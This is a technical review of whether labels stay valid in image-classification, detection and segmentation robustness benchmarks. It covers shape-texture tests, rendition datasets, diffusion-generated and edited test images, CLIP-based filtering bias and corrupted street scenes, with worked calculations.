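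| Change | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 tiles shuffled (overall shape) | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| 6 × 6 tiles shuffled (local shape) | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Surfaces smoothed (texture) | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour removed | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small image tiles reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The result for ResNet-50 with modern training suggests that much of this weakness comes from the training method.

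Small tiles also fail to preserve some labels. People named about 74% of those pictures correctly and the basic network about 26%, so people succeeded where the network failed on at least roughly half of them. But for the quarter that people missed, the network's errors may be weak evidence of which cue it uses.

### Were the two kinds of damage equal?

Shuffling an image's tiles and smoothing the image are hard to compare for the same reason as ImageNet-C's blur and noise, because they have no common unit. If shuffling destroys more evidence about the class than smoothing does, any model will lose more accuracy from it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection in reply to Burgert and colleagues.

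They note that sliding a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the usual measures of preserved shape, though the object is obviously still recognisable. Their alternative is an index of how far a change mixes the categories together. They describe each picture by a fixed set of measurements of fine and coarse detail, and find the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in clean photographs. They then calculate J, the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories, and define

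index = 1 − J for changed pictures / J for clean pictures.

If J falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, with a distortion that bends the picture along a grid, which disturbs shape. At similar index values, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under the grid distortion, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

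The reversal is hard to attribute to the matching alone, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the main image changes Burgert and colleagues used. Blur also damages shape. At one representative setting, a measure of how well brightness changes at the outlines match the original fell to 57% of its clean value.

The index may also be misleading. It reduces each picture to at most 512 numbers and learns to separate the categories from only 800 pictures, the same ones used to calculate J for clean photographs. Some of that separation is probably due to overfitting, so even a harmless change could undo it. Jiang and colleagues did not ask people to name the changed pictures, so equal index values do not necessarily mean that equal numbers of labels were preserved. They say their conclusions depend on the changes, models and measurements they chose.

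### One cue per picture

Kim and colleagues avoid the choice between two labels by showing only one cue at a time. They tested 88 people on the cue-conflict pictures and on their new ones, asking for the shape class in half the tasks and the texture class in the other half. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people's agreement on the cue-conflict pictures was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People in the 2018 study had recognised nearly all the texture photographs when shown on their own, so the style transfer probably made the textures harder to identify.

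The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, test shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, test texture. People agreed much better on these pictures, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

Shape and texture are scored separately, using all of ImageNet's classes. For each picture, a model scores 1 divided by the rank it gives the right class, so first place earns 1 and second place earns 1/2. The average over the shape pictures is its shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity. For ResNet-50, texture sensitivity was 0.49 of the sum of the two, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the older test.

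This largely solves the labelling problem, since a picture with one recognisable cue has one natural label. But the shape and texture halves use different classes, so a model might do better on one half because the classes in that half are easier. The new test also cannot show which cue a model follows when the two conflict, which was the original question. ResNet-50 can recognise both cues about equally well in isolation and still follow texture when they conflict.

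### Collecting drawings and toys

Style transfer makes a new picture from a photograph. Rendition benchmarks instead collect existing artworks and objects, so somebody has to label each one. ImageNet's organisers had asked for photographs, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) deliberately gathered renditions instead, and its ImageNet-R dataset contains 30,000 of them across 200 ImageNet classes.

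The images in ImageNet-R came mainly from Flickr searches that combined class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". From the results for "lighthouse cartoon", for example, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers selected the pictures that were renditions of lighthouses. Graduate students then checked that each remaining picture had the right label and did not contain several classes. Limiting the dataset to 200 classes also made labelling easier, because annotators did not have to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

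*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 sketch-like pictures covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers searched Google for "sketch of" plus each class name, limited the results to black-and-white images, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. They added flipped and rotated copies to classes that had too few pictures left.

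When Hendrycks and colleagues reused these drawings in ImageNet-R, they left out mirrored duplicates, all-black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected. A mirrored copy usually keeps its label but counts the same drawing twice in the score, while a black image contains no evidence for any class. A wrongly collected class can lower a model's score for recognising pirate ships when the pictures show something else.

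The difference in checking may partly explain the difference in label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated these errors using the shared answers, which differed from the recorded label in 5.0% of cases on ImageNet-R and 13.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, the shared answers differed from corrected labels in 3.0% and 4.7% of cases, respectively. The gap between the benchmark and ordinary photographs is larger for ImageNet-Sketch, which could also be because it has more classes that resemble one another.

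Neither excess is nearly large enough to explain why older models failed on renditions. ResNet-50's error rose from 7.9% on photographs of the 200 classes to 63.9% on ImageNet-R. Label errors matter much more in collections of images selected because models misclassified them. Guo reports that one annotator judged 41% of the labels wrong in the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from other datasets, including sketches and renditions, or 57% after a correction for errors the annotator probably missed. Those figures cover only the selected failures, so they don't measure the error rate in the full collections.

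### Is a drawing of an elephant an elephant?

ImageNet-R labels a drawing of an elephant as an elephant. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by noting that people recognise line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs. In *VisAlign*, a dataset that compares models' answers with people's, Lee and colleagues instead put 100 drawings, sculptures and other renditions in the "Must-Abstain" group, including some from ImageNet-R. The correct response to these is to name none of the dataset's ten animals. A model that names the animal in such a picture is therefore marked correct on ImageNet-R and incorrect on *VisAlign*.

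Lee and colleagues restrict their animal classes to photorealistic pictures because the boundary is otherwise unclear, and someone could claim that a box with four sticks and a wavy line is an elephant. This is a reasonable way to define a class, but it does not show that people fail to recognise ordinary drawings. Deciding whether an image is a realistic picture of an animal is different from deciding what the image depicts.

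The boundary between photographs and renditions is also uncertain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorts images by texture. Natural images keep fine surface detail, while renditions typically have flat or simplified textures. It classes collages and photographs with large stylised elements as ambiguous. By this rule, a sharp photograph of a plush elephant might count as natural, although ImageNet-R's builders searched for plush objects as renditions.

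Volkov and colleagues faced the same problem when their annotators asked whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. In ReImageNet, they label the object with the class it imitates and add a separate "rendition" mark. Of the photographs with a single ImageNet class, 410 have only this mark, so ImageNet contains renditions despite its original rule. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, was 9.8 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on single-class images overall, compared with a drop of 2.3 points for GPT-5.4. Because the mark is separate from the class, a researcher can include these pictures under ImageNet-R's rule or exclude them under a photographs-only rule without relabelling them.

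## Generated and edited test images

The builder of a rendition benchmark labels existing pictures, while a builder using an image generator starts with the label. The builder writes a class name such as "goldfinch" into a prompt and records it as the label of the resulting picture. ImageNet's search queries worked in much the same way. In both cases, the label is only a guess until someone looks at the picture.

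### How a diffusion model makes and edits pictures

Most of these benchmarks use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise. Its developers mix each training photograph with random noise,

noisy picture = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a ranges from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At a = 0.25, the photograph keeps half its strength and the noise dominates. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and a caption. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise, subtracts a little of what the network predicts, and repeats this many times. A common way to strengthen the influence of the prompt is to run the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference.

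A diffusion model edits a photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise, guided by a new text prompt. It can protect the object with a mask, or by reusing the network's attention maps, which show which part of the picture each word affected.

Suppose the prompt is "a goldfinch in the snow". The label can go wrong in several ways:

- The model ignores part of the prompt and draws a snowy twig with no bird.
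- It misreads the class name. This is a bigger risk for "crane", which names two ImageNet classes, a bird and a machine.
- In an edited photograph, the snow spreads onto the bird and covers the markings that identify its species.
- A second object appears, such as a birdhouse.
- The bird comes out as a mixture, with a goldfinch's wings and a house finch's head.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) includes a test of how much an edit to one attribute affects the others. The test uses 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as colour or material, and measures the change in a model's confidence that the other attributes are present.

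### Unusual backgrounds and materials

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used pictures generated from text alone. Its prompts combined 113 object categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, as in "a backpack in the wheat field". One version of CLIP classified 94% to 96% of the pictures correctly. To make the test harder, the researchers kept only pictures that four models, three of them versions of CLIP, all misclassified.

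The human check matters a great deal because selecting pictures that a model fails on concentrates label errors, as it did in ImageNet-Hard. CLIP failed on only about 4% to 6% of the pictures. If 1% of all the pictures lacked the object and CLIP failed on every one of those, they would make up about a sixth to a quarter of its failures.

Graduate students reviewed the pictures first. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then answered two questions about each picture: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the object shown could be used as one. The researchers discarded the answers of workers who failed hidden checks, such as a ladle presented as a chair. The 679 remaining workers reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of the pictures. This agreement rate is not a label error rate, and the workers, like ImageNet's annotators, judged only one proposed class. The question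 about use is especially loose, since a person could use a deep measuring cup as a ladle.

The final ImageNet-D set has 4,835 pictures. ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on ImageNet-D. A version of CLIP not used for selection fell from 68.0% to 21.9%. If 9% of the labels were wrong and ResNet-101 missed all of those pictures, its accuracy on the rest would still be only 13.9%, so wrong labels explain very little of its drop.

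Most of the drop probably comes from the selection rather than the strange backgrounds. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the version of CLIP not used in the selection scored 11.1%, lower than on ImageNet-D.

The multimodal models' scores aren't comparable with these, because each model had to choose between only two categories, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP scored as most likely. Random guessing would therefore score 50%. LLaVA fell from 79.3% to 49.7%, no better than guessing.

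### Changing everything except the object

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited real photographs, using a mask to protect the animal in each. They added noise to the whole picture, then used a network to remove it step by step. At every step they put back the original animal, with the matching amount of noise, so the network redrew only the background. They could also steer the background towards simpler or more complex patterns, or use a classifier's errors to steer it towards patterns that made the classifier fail.

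The dataset has 47,872 pictures, made by applying each of 11 edits to 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes. Some edits move, turn or shrink the animal. The researchers used automatic measures to check that the edited pictures still resembled ImageNet photographs, but these measures don't test whether the labels are still correct. The researchers report no human check of the labels.

More complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.23 percentage points on average. For ResNet-50 the drop was 13.4 points, compared with 2.0 from adding and removing noise without steering the result. The diffusion process itself therefore explains only a small part of the drop. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 29.9 points with backgrounds chosen to fool a classifier.

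The mask makes it unlikely that the original object's class will change, but it doesn't stop the network from drawing a second object. In one example, a model predicted "spider web" for a night snake on a complex background. If the background looks like a web, that prediction is partly right, because "spider web" is also an ImageNet class. Backgrounds designed to make a classifier fail carry the greatest risk, since adding a recognisable object from another class is one way to make it fail.

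If the mask is imperfect, the edit can also change the animal. Accuracy fell by 47 points for black widow spiders, one of the worst results. The researchers observe that accuracy fell most for animals with thin limbs on plain backgrounds. Thin legs are hard to mask exactly, so the network may have redrawn some of them, although a busy background would also make intact legs harder to see.

Models scored 18.3 points lower on average when the animal was shrunk to 5% of the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is about 2,500 pixels, or a 50-pixel square. The researchers say people can still recognise an animal that small, but they give no human accuracy figures, and telling two similar species apart at that size is harder.

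### Rewriting the caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edited photographs by changing their captions. One model wrote a caption for each photograph, and a language model changed one element of it, such as the background, an adjective or a secondary object. A diffusion model then redrew the photograph to fit the new caption.

Two automatic filters protect the label and the quality of the picture. The first rejects a caption edit if the changed words are too similar in meaning to the class name, so that "dog" does not become "cat". The second uses CLIP to check that the change in the picture matches the change in the caption. Neither filter directly checks whether the labelled object is still there. In one image labelled "space bar", the edit turned a typewriter into a stapler. The caption filter accepted the edit because "typewriter" was not close enough in meaning to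 "space bar", but the space bar disappeared with the typewriter.

The method produced 781 edited pictures across 15 ImageNet classes. Fifteen people rated a random sample of 50 and, on average, found the original label still plausible for 95% of the sample. The figure was 99% for changed adjectives and 93% for changed backgrounds. "Plausible" is a lower standard than "correct", and the paper does not separately report agreement between raters.

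ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.86% on the original photographs to 74.01% on the edited ones. When the diffusion model redrew the photographs with the captions unchanged, accuracy stayed at 79.86%. This control rules out general damage from redrawing, but it can't show whether the edits made any labels wrong, because the control images weren't edited.

### How much of the drop could wrong labels explain?

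Let d be the share of edited pictures that have lost their label, v the model's accuracy on the pictures that kept it, and w its accuracy on those that lost it. The overall accuracy is (1 − d)v + dw, so wrong labels lower it by

d × (v − w).

If 5% of the labels are wrong and ResNet-50 misses all of those pictures (w = 0), its accuracy on the valid pictures is 74.01 / 0.95 = 77.9%. Wrong labels then explain 0.05 × 77.9 = 3.9 points of its 5.85-point drop, or two-thirds. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

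| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Edited accuracy (%) | Reported drop (points) | Drop left if 5% of labels are wrong and all of those count as errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 79.0 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 81.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 48.3 | 8.0 | 5.4 |

For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, wrong labels could explain the entire drop. This is a worst case, because a model may still predict the recorded label when the object is gone. If ResNet-50 predicted the recorded label for half of the wrongly labelled pictures, wrong labels would explain only 1.3 points of its drop. Some labels may already have been wrong in ImageNet, which would have lowered accuracy before the edit too.

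The 5% estimate comes from only 50 pictures, so its standard error is about three percentage points. If the true error rate were 1%, wrong labels would explain at most 0.7 points of ResNet-50's drop, but at 8% they could explain all of it. A check of 50 pictures is therefore too small for interpreting a drop of this size, though it would be enough for a drop of 50 points.

### What the dataset means by "plate"

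A generator can also draw the right object in a form that the dataset rarely contains. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". Nearly all the generated plates were empty, whereas most ImageNet plates have food on them. An ImageNet classifier got only 2% of the generated images right, but the missing food, and not just the grass, may explain the low accuracy.

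To correct for this, the researchers learned a new "word" for each ImageNet class. They kept the diffusion model fixed and adjusted the list of numbers representing the word until prompts containing it best reproduced the class's training photographs. With the learned word for "plate", accuracy was 90% on ordinary generated pictures and 75% on plates in grass. It fell to 6% when they asked for empty plates, so the missing food had caused most of the original failure. Tests on real photographs of plates with and without food confirmed this.

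An empty plate is still a plate, so the labels in this example were valid and the classifier did fail. However, the explanation of the failure was wrong. Checking only whether the label is correct would miss this kind of error.

The learned words can also reproduce ImageNet's labeling mistakes. For example, a word learned from the "tiger cat" pictures would probably produce mostly tabbies and tigers.

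Vendrow and colleagues filtered the pictures by using CLIP to score how closely each one matched the class name and the requested change. They set the class threshold so that a fifth of genuine ImageNet photographs would fail. The two filters together kept 92.6% of pictures with no requested change, 59.3% of those meant to show fog and 29.9% of those meant to show an added person. A picture could fail because the fog or the person was missing, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the object was missing.

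In the human check, five workers judged each grid of 48 pictures by selecting the ones that contained the class. They selected generated pictures more often than pictures from Bing, and filtering raised the rate further. This supports the method in general, but the check covered only five kinds of change, compared with 23 in the finished benchmark.

### Label loss at each strength

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, a successor in which the strength of a change can vary continuously. For each class and each change, such as snow or cartoon style, they trained a small add-on to the diffusion model with adjustable strength. They switched the add-on off during the early steps of image generation, which determine the layout, so that increasing its strength makes the snow heavier while the scene stays roughly the same.

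They also measured how many labels stayed correct at each strength. They generated pictures of 100 classes with snow or cartoon style and started from 2,966 whose unchanged versions passed an automatic check. Classifiers accepted the easy pictures, and two of 14 graduate students looked at each of the roughly 2,700 others. The table gives the share that still clearly belonged to the class.

| Slider setting | Pictures still in the class | Share |
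|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,966 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 2,906 | 98.0% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 2,498 | 84.2% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 71.1% |

At the highest setting, 29% of the pictures no longer clearly showed the class. A model that recognised 80% of the clear pictures and none of the others would score 23 points lower than on the clear pictures alone. Some of the 29% were partial matches, such as a ladybird without its black spots, so a model might still classify a few of them correctly.

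The finished benchmark has 14 kinds of change and 192,168 pictures, less than half of the 420,000 generated. In a final check, two people looked at each of 300 random pictures, and three pictures (1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 3%) did not show the class. This rate is an average over all six settings, and about 50 pictures per setting is too few to estimate the rate reliably at the highest setting, where errors are most likely.

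In one comparison, the accuracy of three models fell by 5 to 11 points on snow and cartoon pictures. A 1% label error rate could explain at most one of those points. But an image can have more than one correct label. Models often failed abruptly on cartoon pictures at a setting of 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the models may have predicted "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and a reasonable description of a cartoon.

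### Filtering with CLIP and then testing CLIP

An automatic filter can bias a benchmark in favour of models that resemble it. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, 90 of which show the right object, and CLIP recognises 72 of those 90. A filter that keeps only what CLIP recognises discards the other 18 valid pictures. CLIP then scores 100% on the remaining valid pictures, although its accuracy on all 90 is 80%. Another model that also recognises 80% of the 90, but whose errors are independent of CLIP's, would score about 80% after filtering and look worse than CLIP.

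Filters used in practice have a looser threshold, so the effect should be smaller, but Dünkel and colleagues found clear signs of it. On their hand-labelled pictures, a filter based only on CLIP removed 90% of those that had lost their class and 36% of those that had kept it. It removed so many hard but valid pictures that ResNet-50 appeared more robust than it did on the pictures people had approved.

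Their own filter combines CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the text with two measures of how much the picture has changed, one of which comes from DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. It removed 88% of the bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones, and ResNet-50's results on the filtered set were close to its results on the human-approved set. The researchers collected the hand-labelled pictures to choose a filter, so these figures may slightly overstate how well it works. They also tested versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which may still have an advantage because the filter uses both models.

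ImageNet-D has the opposite bias because its images were selected from those that CLIP got wrong, so its scores are a poor basis for comparing CLIP with unrelated models.

Stable Diffusion is also linked to CLIP, because it uses a CLIP-type model to encode the prompt. If that model represents a class name incorrectly, the generated image may show the wrong thing, a CLIP filter may accept it, and CLIP may then be scored as correct for giving it the intended label. Human reviewers can catch the error if they know the class well or look it up.

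### Newer editors and newer checks

Recent work uses stronger image editors, but some of the same problems remain. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to make pictures that contradict expectations, for example by changing an animal's colour or a road sign's shape while keeping everything else the same. The researchers rejected some of the results. The rejections were consistent with Gemini having a bias toward familiar colours and shapes, though some rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or of poor quality. Robustness benchmarks need these unfamiliar combinations, so label loss may be most common in the most interesting test images.

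*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds a check on where an edit was made. The researchers edited photographs with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, used other models to outline the target object, and required a large change inside the outline and very little outside it. For a background edit, a benchmark builder could reverse the rule and require the object to stay the same. This would detect snow spreading onto a goldfinch, but not a birdhouse appearing behind the goldfinch.

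*DreamRealm* (2026) replaces CLIP with a multimodal language model. It edits a photograph to make a wrong answer to a question correct, so the label is meant to change. The language model then answers the question from the edited photograph without being given the intended answer, which is a stricter test than asking whether a proposed label fits. But the same model also writes the editing instructions, so a misinterpretation could affect both the edit and the check. People therefore review individual edits separately.

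### Pasted, rendered and generated objects

Older methods don't need some of these checks because they start with a known object. ImageNet-9, for example, contains objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. Other datasets contain scenes rendered from 3D models.

| Method | What the method keeps fixed | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste | The object's pixels | The cut-out's edges, and other objects in the new background |
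| 3D rendering | The object's identity and shape | Whether the object is visible and looks like its class |
| Diffusion with a mask (ImageNet-E) | The pixels inside the mask | Parts outside the mask, and new objects |
| Diffusion from an edited caption (LANCE) | Nothing for certain | The whole picture |
| Diffusion from text alone (ImageNet-D) | Nothing for certain | The whole picture |

Methods with stronger guarantees of label preservation tend to produce less natural pictures. Li and colleagues compared pasting with diffusion for resized animals, using a standard measure of distance from real photographs. Pasting scored 50.6 and diffusion 32.6, where a lower score means closer to real photographs. A model may therefore fail on a pasted picture because of its visible edges rather than the new background. Rendering requires a 3D model for every class, and Dünkel and colleagues note that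 weather such as snow is very hard to render.

An image rendered from a perfect 3D model can still be an invalid test item, since the camera may view a chair from directly below or from behind a tree. But a renderer can count how many of the object's pixels are visible, so a benchmark builder can set a minimum without using a recognition model.

Rendered scenes could also serve as a control for generated ones. If a model fails on generated pictures of chairs on a beach but succeeds on rendered ones, the benchmark's builder has a reason to recheck the generated labels. The generated scenes might just be harder, so the comparison can only show which labels human reviewers should check first.

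## Detection and segmentation under corruption

In object detection, a model draws a box around each object and names its class. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel, and the label is a map of these classes called a mask. Labels for both tasks record locations as well as classes, so a corruption can make one part of a label wrong and leave the rest correct. For example, a distant pedestrian may disappear from a street scene, or the edge of a car may move, while everything else stays recognizable.

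### Scoring boxes and pixels

Both tasks use the same overlap score as the study of random crops, shared area divided by total area, usually called intersection over union (IoU). For segmentation, researchers usually pool the pixels of all test images, calculate the IoU for each class, and average over the classes to get the mean IoU.

A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a recorded box reaches a threshold, often 50%. Each recorded box can match only one prediction. The detector gives every box a confidence score, and the boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of recorded objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It reaches 100% if the detector finds every recorded object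 and ranks all its correct boxes above any incorrect ones.

### A pedestrian 12 pixels tall

Suppose a distant pedestrian is 12 pixels tall, 5 pixels wide and 40 brightness steps darker than the road. At level 1 of ImageNet-C's defocus blur, the averaging disk covers 29 pixels. When the disk is centred on the pedestrian, 27 of those pixels are part of the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's middle keeps 27/29 of its contrast with the road, about 37 steps.

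At level 5 the disk covers 317 pixels, but the pedestrian covers only 60. The contrast falls to at most 40 × 60/317, or about 8 steps, in a smudge roughly 32 pixels tall and 25 wide. A viewer might notice the smudge but could hardly tell it is a person. A nearby pedestrian 120 pixels tall and 50 wide keeps full contrast in the middle because the disk fits inside the figure.

When blur erases a distant pedestrian but not a nearby one, the label file still lists both. If blur erases 30 of 100 labeled pedestrians and a detector finds the other 70 without a false alarm, its AP is 70%, although it found everyone who was visible. Segmentation scores are affected less because they count pixels, and a nearby pedestrian can cover 100 times as many as a distant one.

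### Boundaries that move

Some corruptions displace objects. The elastic transform bends the image, and glass blur swaps nearby pixels at random. Zoom blur averages several enlarged copies of the image, which smears objects outwards from the centre. If the benchmark keeps the original bounding box, a detector that fits its box tightly to the displaced object overlaps less with the original box.

When a box w pixels wide shifts sideways by s pixels, its IoU with its old position is (w − s)/(w + s). A two-pixel shift gives an IoU of 3/7 (43%) for the distant pedestrian and 48/52 (92%) for the nearby one. At a 50% threshold, the distant pedestrian counts as missed and the detector's box counts as a false alarm, so one displaced label lowers both recall and precision. Two pixels is a small shift for the elastic transform, even at level 1.

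When a corruption is purely geometric, the benchmark's builder can apply the same change to the labels as to the image. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, did this when they added barrel distortion, the bulging that some camera lenses produce. They warn that the program must copy each pixel's class from its nearest neighbour and never average neighbouring classes. Masks store classes as numbers, and in the usual numbering for street scenes a person is 11, a rider 12 and a car 13, so averaging along the border between a person and a car would mislabel a strip of pixels as rider.

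Zoom blur leaves several overlapping outlines of the same car, so no single line is the right boundary and bending the mask doesn't help. An accurate mask would need a band of uncertain pixels around the car.

### Detectors on corrupted photographs

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severity levels to the everyday photographs in Pascal VOC and COCO and the street scenes in Cityscapes. For each dataset, they averaged AP over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity and divided the result by AP on the clean images. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone.

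| Dataset | Clean AP | Average corrupted AP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which fits the blur example, but they did not report results by object size. The Pascal figure is also hard to compare with the other two. The Pascal score counts any box with an IoU of at least 50% as correct, while the COCO and Cityscapes scores average over thresholds from 50% to 95% and so penalise small displacements more. The gap between COCO and Cityscapes is better evidence because both use the stricter measure.

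The researchers report no human check of the corrupted pictures and no adjustment of the bounding boxes for the elastic transform. They say that objects in one picture with added snow are "still clearly visible to a human eye", but this doesn't cover the other corruptions and severity levels.

Adding restyled copies of the training pictures raised AP on corrupted Cityscapes from 12.2 to 17.2 and left clean AP almost unchanged. At least 5 of the 24 points that the ordinary detector lost were recoverable without changing the labels, so label loss cannot explain the whole drop. It is unknown how much of the other 19 points is due to model failures, vanished objects or displaced boxes.

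Structural similarity, which Kar and colleagues used to match severity levels, correlated only weakly (0.48) with the share of performance the detector kept, so image statistics would not settle the question either.

### Segmentation on corrupted photographs

Kamann and Rother tested segmentation on nearly 400,000 corrupted images made from Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Of the 19 corruptions they used, 16 came from ImageNet-C and its additional set. They found the existing ones unrealistic, so they designed the other three: camera noise that is stronger in dark areas, lens blur and barrel distortion.

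The test omits zoom blur, the elastic transform and pixelation, and the description of the corruptions does not explain why. Omitting the first two avoids some displaced boundaries, but the test still includes glass blur, which also displaces boundaries, and leaves its masks unchanged.

The table gives the mean IoU on Cityscapes for the DeepLabv3+ variant that performed best on clean images among those with the standard architecture.

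| Corruption | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6 |
| Lens blur | 76.4 |
| Barrel distortion (mask bent too) | 71.0 |
| Fog | 64.1 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 |
| Glass blur | 52.0 |
| Frost | 20.2 |
| Snow | 18.8 |
| Gaussian noise (levels 1–3 only) | 14.9 |

Glass blur lowered the score by 9 points more than defocus blur did. Displaced boundaries may explain part of this difference, but glass blur also damages texture differently. Barrel distortion is easier to interpret because the mask was distorted along with the image. It lowered this network's score by about 8 points, but another network, GSCNN, fell from 80.9 to 42.7, a drop that displaced labels cannot explain.

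Kamann and Rother averaged most results over all five severity levels but used only the first three for noise, because noise lowered the scores so much. They therefore based the cutoff on model performance, not on whether people could still recognise what was in the images. The levels also differ in strength between datasets. For Gaussian noise, the signal-to-noise ratio was 6.8 at level 3 on Cityscapes and 7.3 at level 5 on Pascal VOC, so the Cityscapes results still included noise about as strong, relative to the signal, as the maximum on Pascal VOC.

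When images were blurred, the networks missed distant people or mistook them for riders. The researchers did not report testing whether human viewers could still see these people, so some of the errors may involve people who were no longer visible to humans either, as with the 12-pixel pedestrian.

Later benchmarks added newer models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) includes Mask2Former and InternImage, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers both segmentation and detection. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses the same reference labels for clean and corrupted images so that the scores are directly comparable. It also notes that corruption can remove the fine structures needed to tell neighbouring regions apart. The clean and corrupted scores then no longer measure the same thing, because only the clean image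 contains enough information to place the boundary.

### Objects that nobody recorded

Detection labels are often incomplete even before the images are corrupted. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four datasets, including KITTI, another collection of street scenes. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, including uncertain and partly visible ones. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then chose its class or answered "can't solve". Finally, experts searched samples of the images for objects still missing from the old and new labels.

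| Dataset | Objects in old labels | Objects in new labels | Missing from old labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% |

Not every addition corrects a mistake. KITTI's original annotators deliberately marked some areas as "don't care", and COCO's labels treat some crowded objects as groups, while the new labels list these objects individually. This may also explain why the two COCO figures are inconsistent, since a 13.1% miss rate implies about 42,000 objects in total, far fewer than the new labels contain.

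A detector can be penalised for correctly finding an object that the labels omit. Suppose a picture shows ten pedestrians, only eight are labelled, and a detector finds all ten. The two unlabelled pedestrians count as false positives. AP falls to 80% if they are the detector's most confident detections, but stays at 100% if they are its least confident. Most unlabelled objects are small, so detectors will often give them low confidence and AP will be closer to 100%.

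Corruption can then hide the error. If blur erases the two unlisted pedestrians, the false alarms disappear and AP can rise from 80% to 100%, even though the detector finds fewer people.

The effect of the new labels on clean scores varied by dataset and detector. The score of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes class names as text, rose from 34.2 to 43.8 on Cityscapes and from 29.2 to 39.4 on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues think that many of the KITTI detections previously counted as false alarms were correct. Grounding DINO's score on COCO fell from 56.9 to 52.1, mainly because it missed many of the newly labeled small objects. RT-DETR, a detector fine-tuned on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on KITTI, probably because it had learned to leave out the same objects as the original annotators.

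The paper describes the rankings as largely stable, but Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes.

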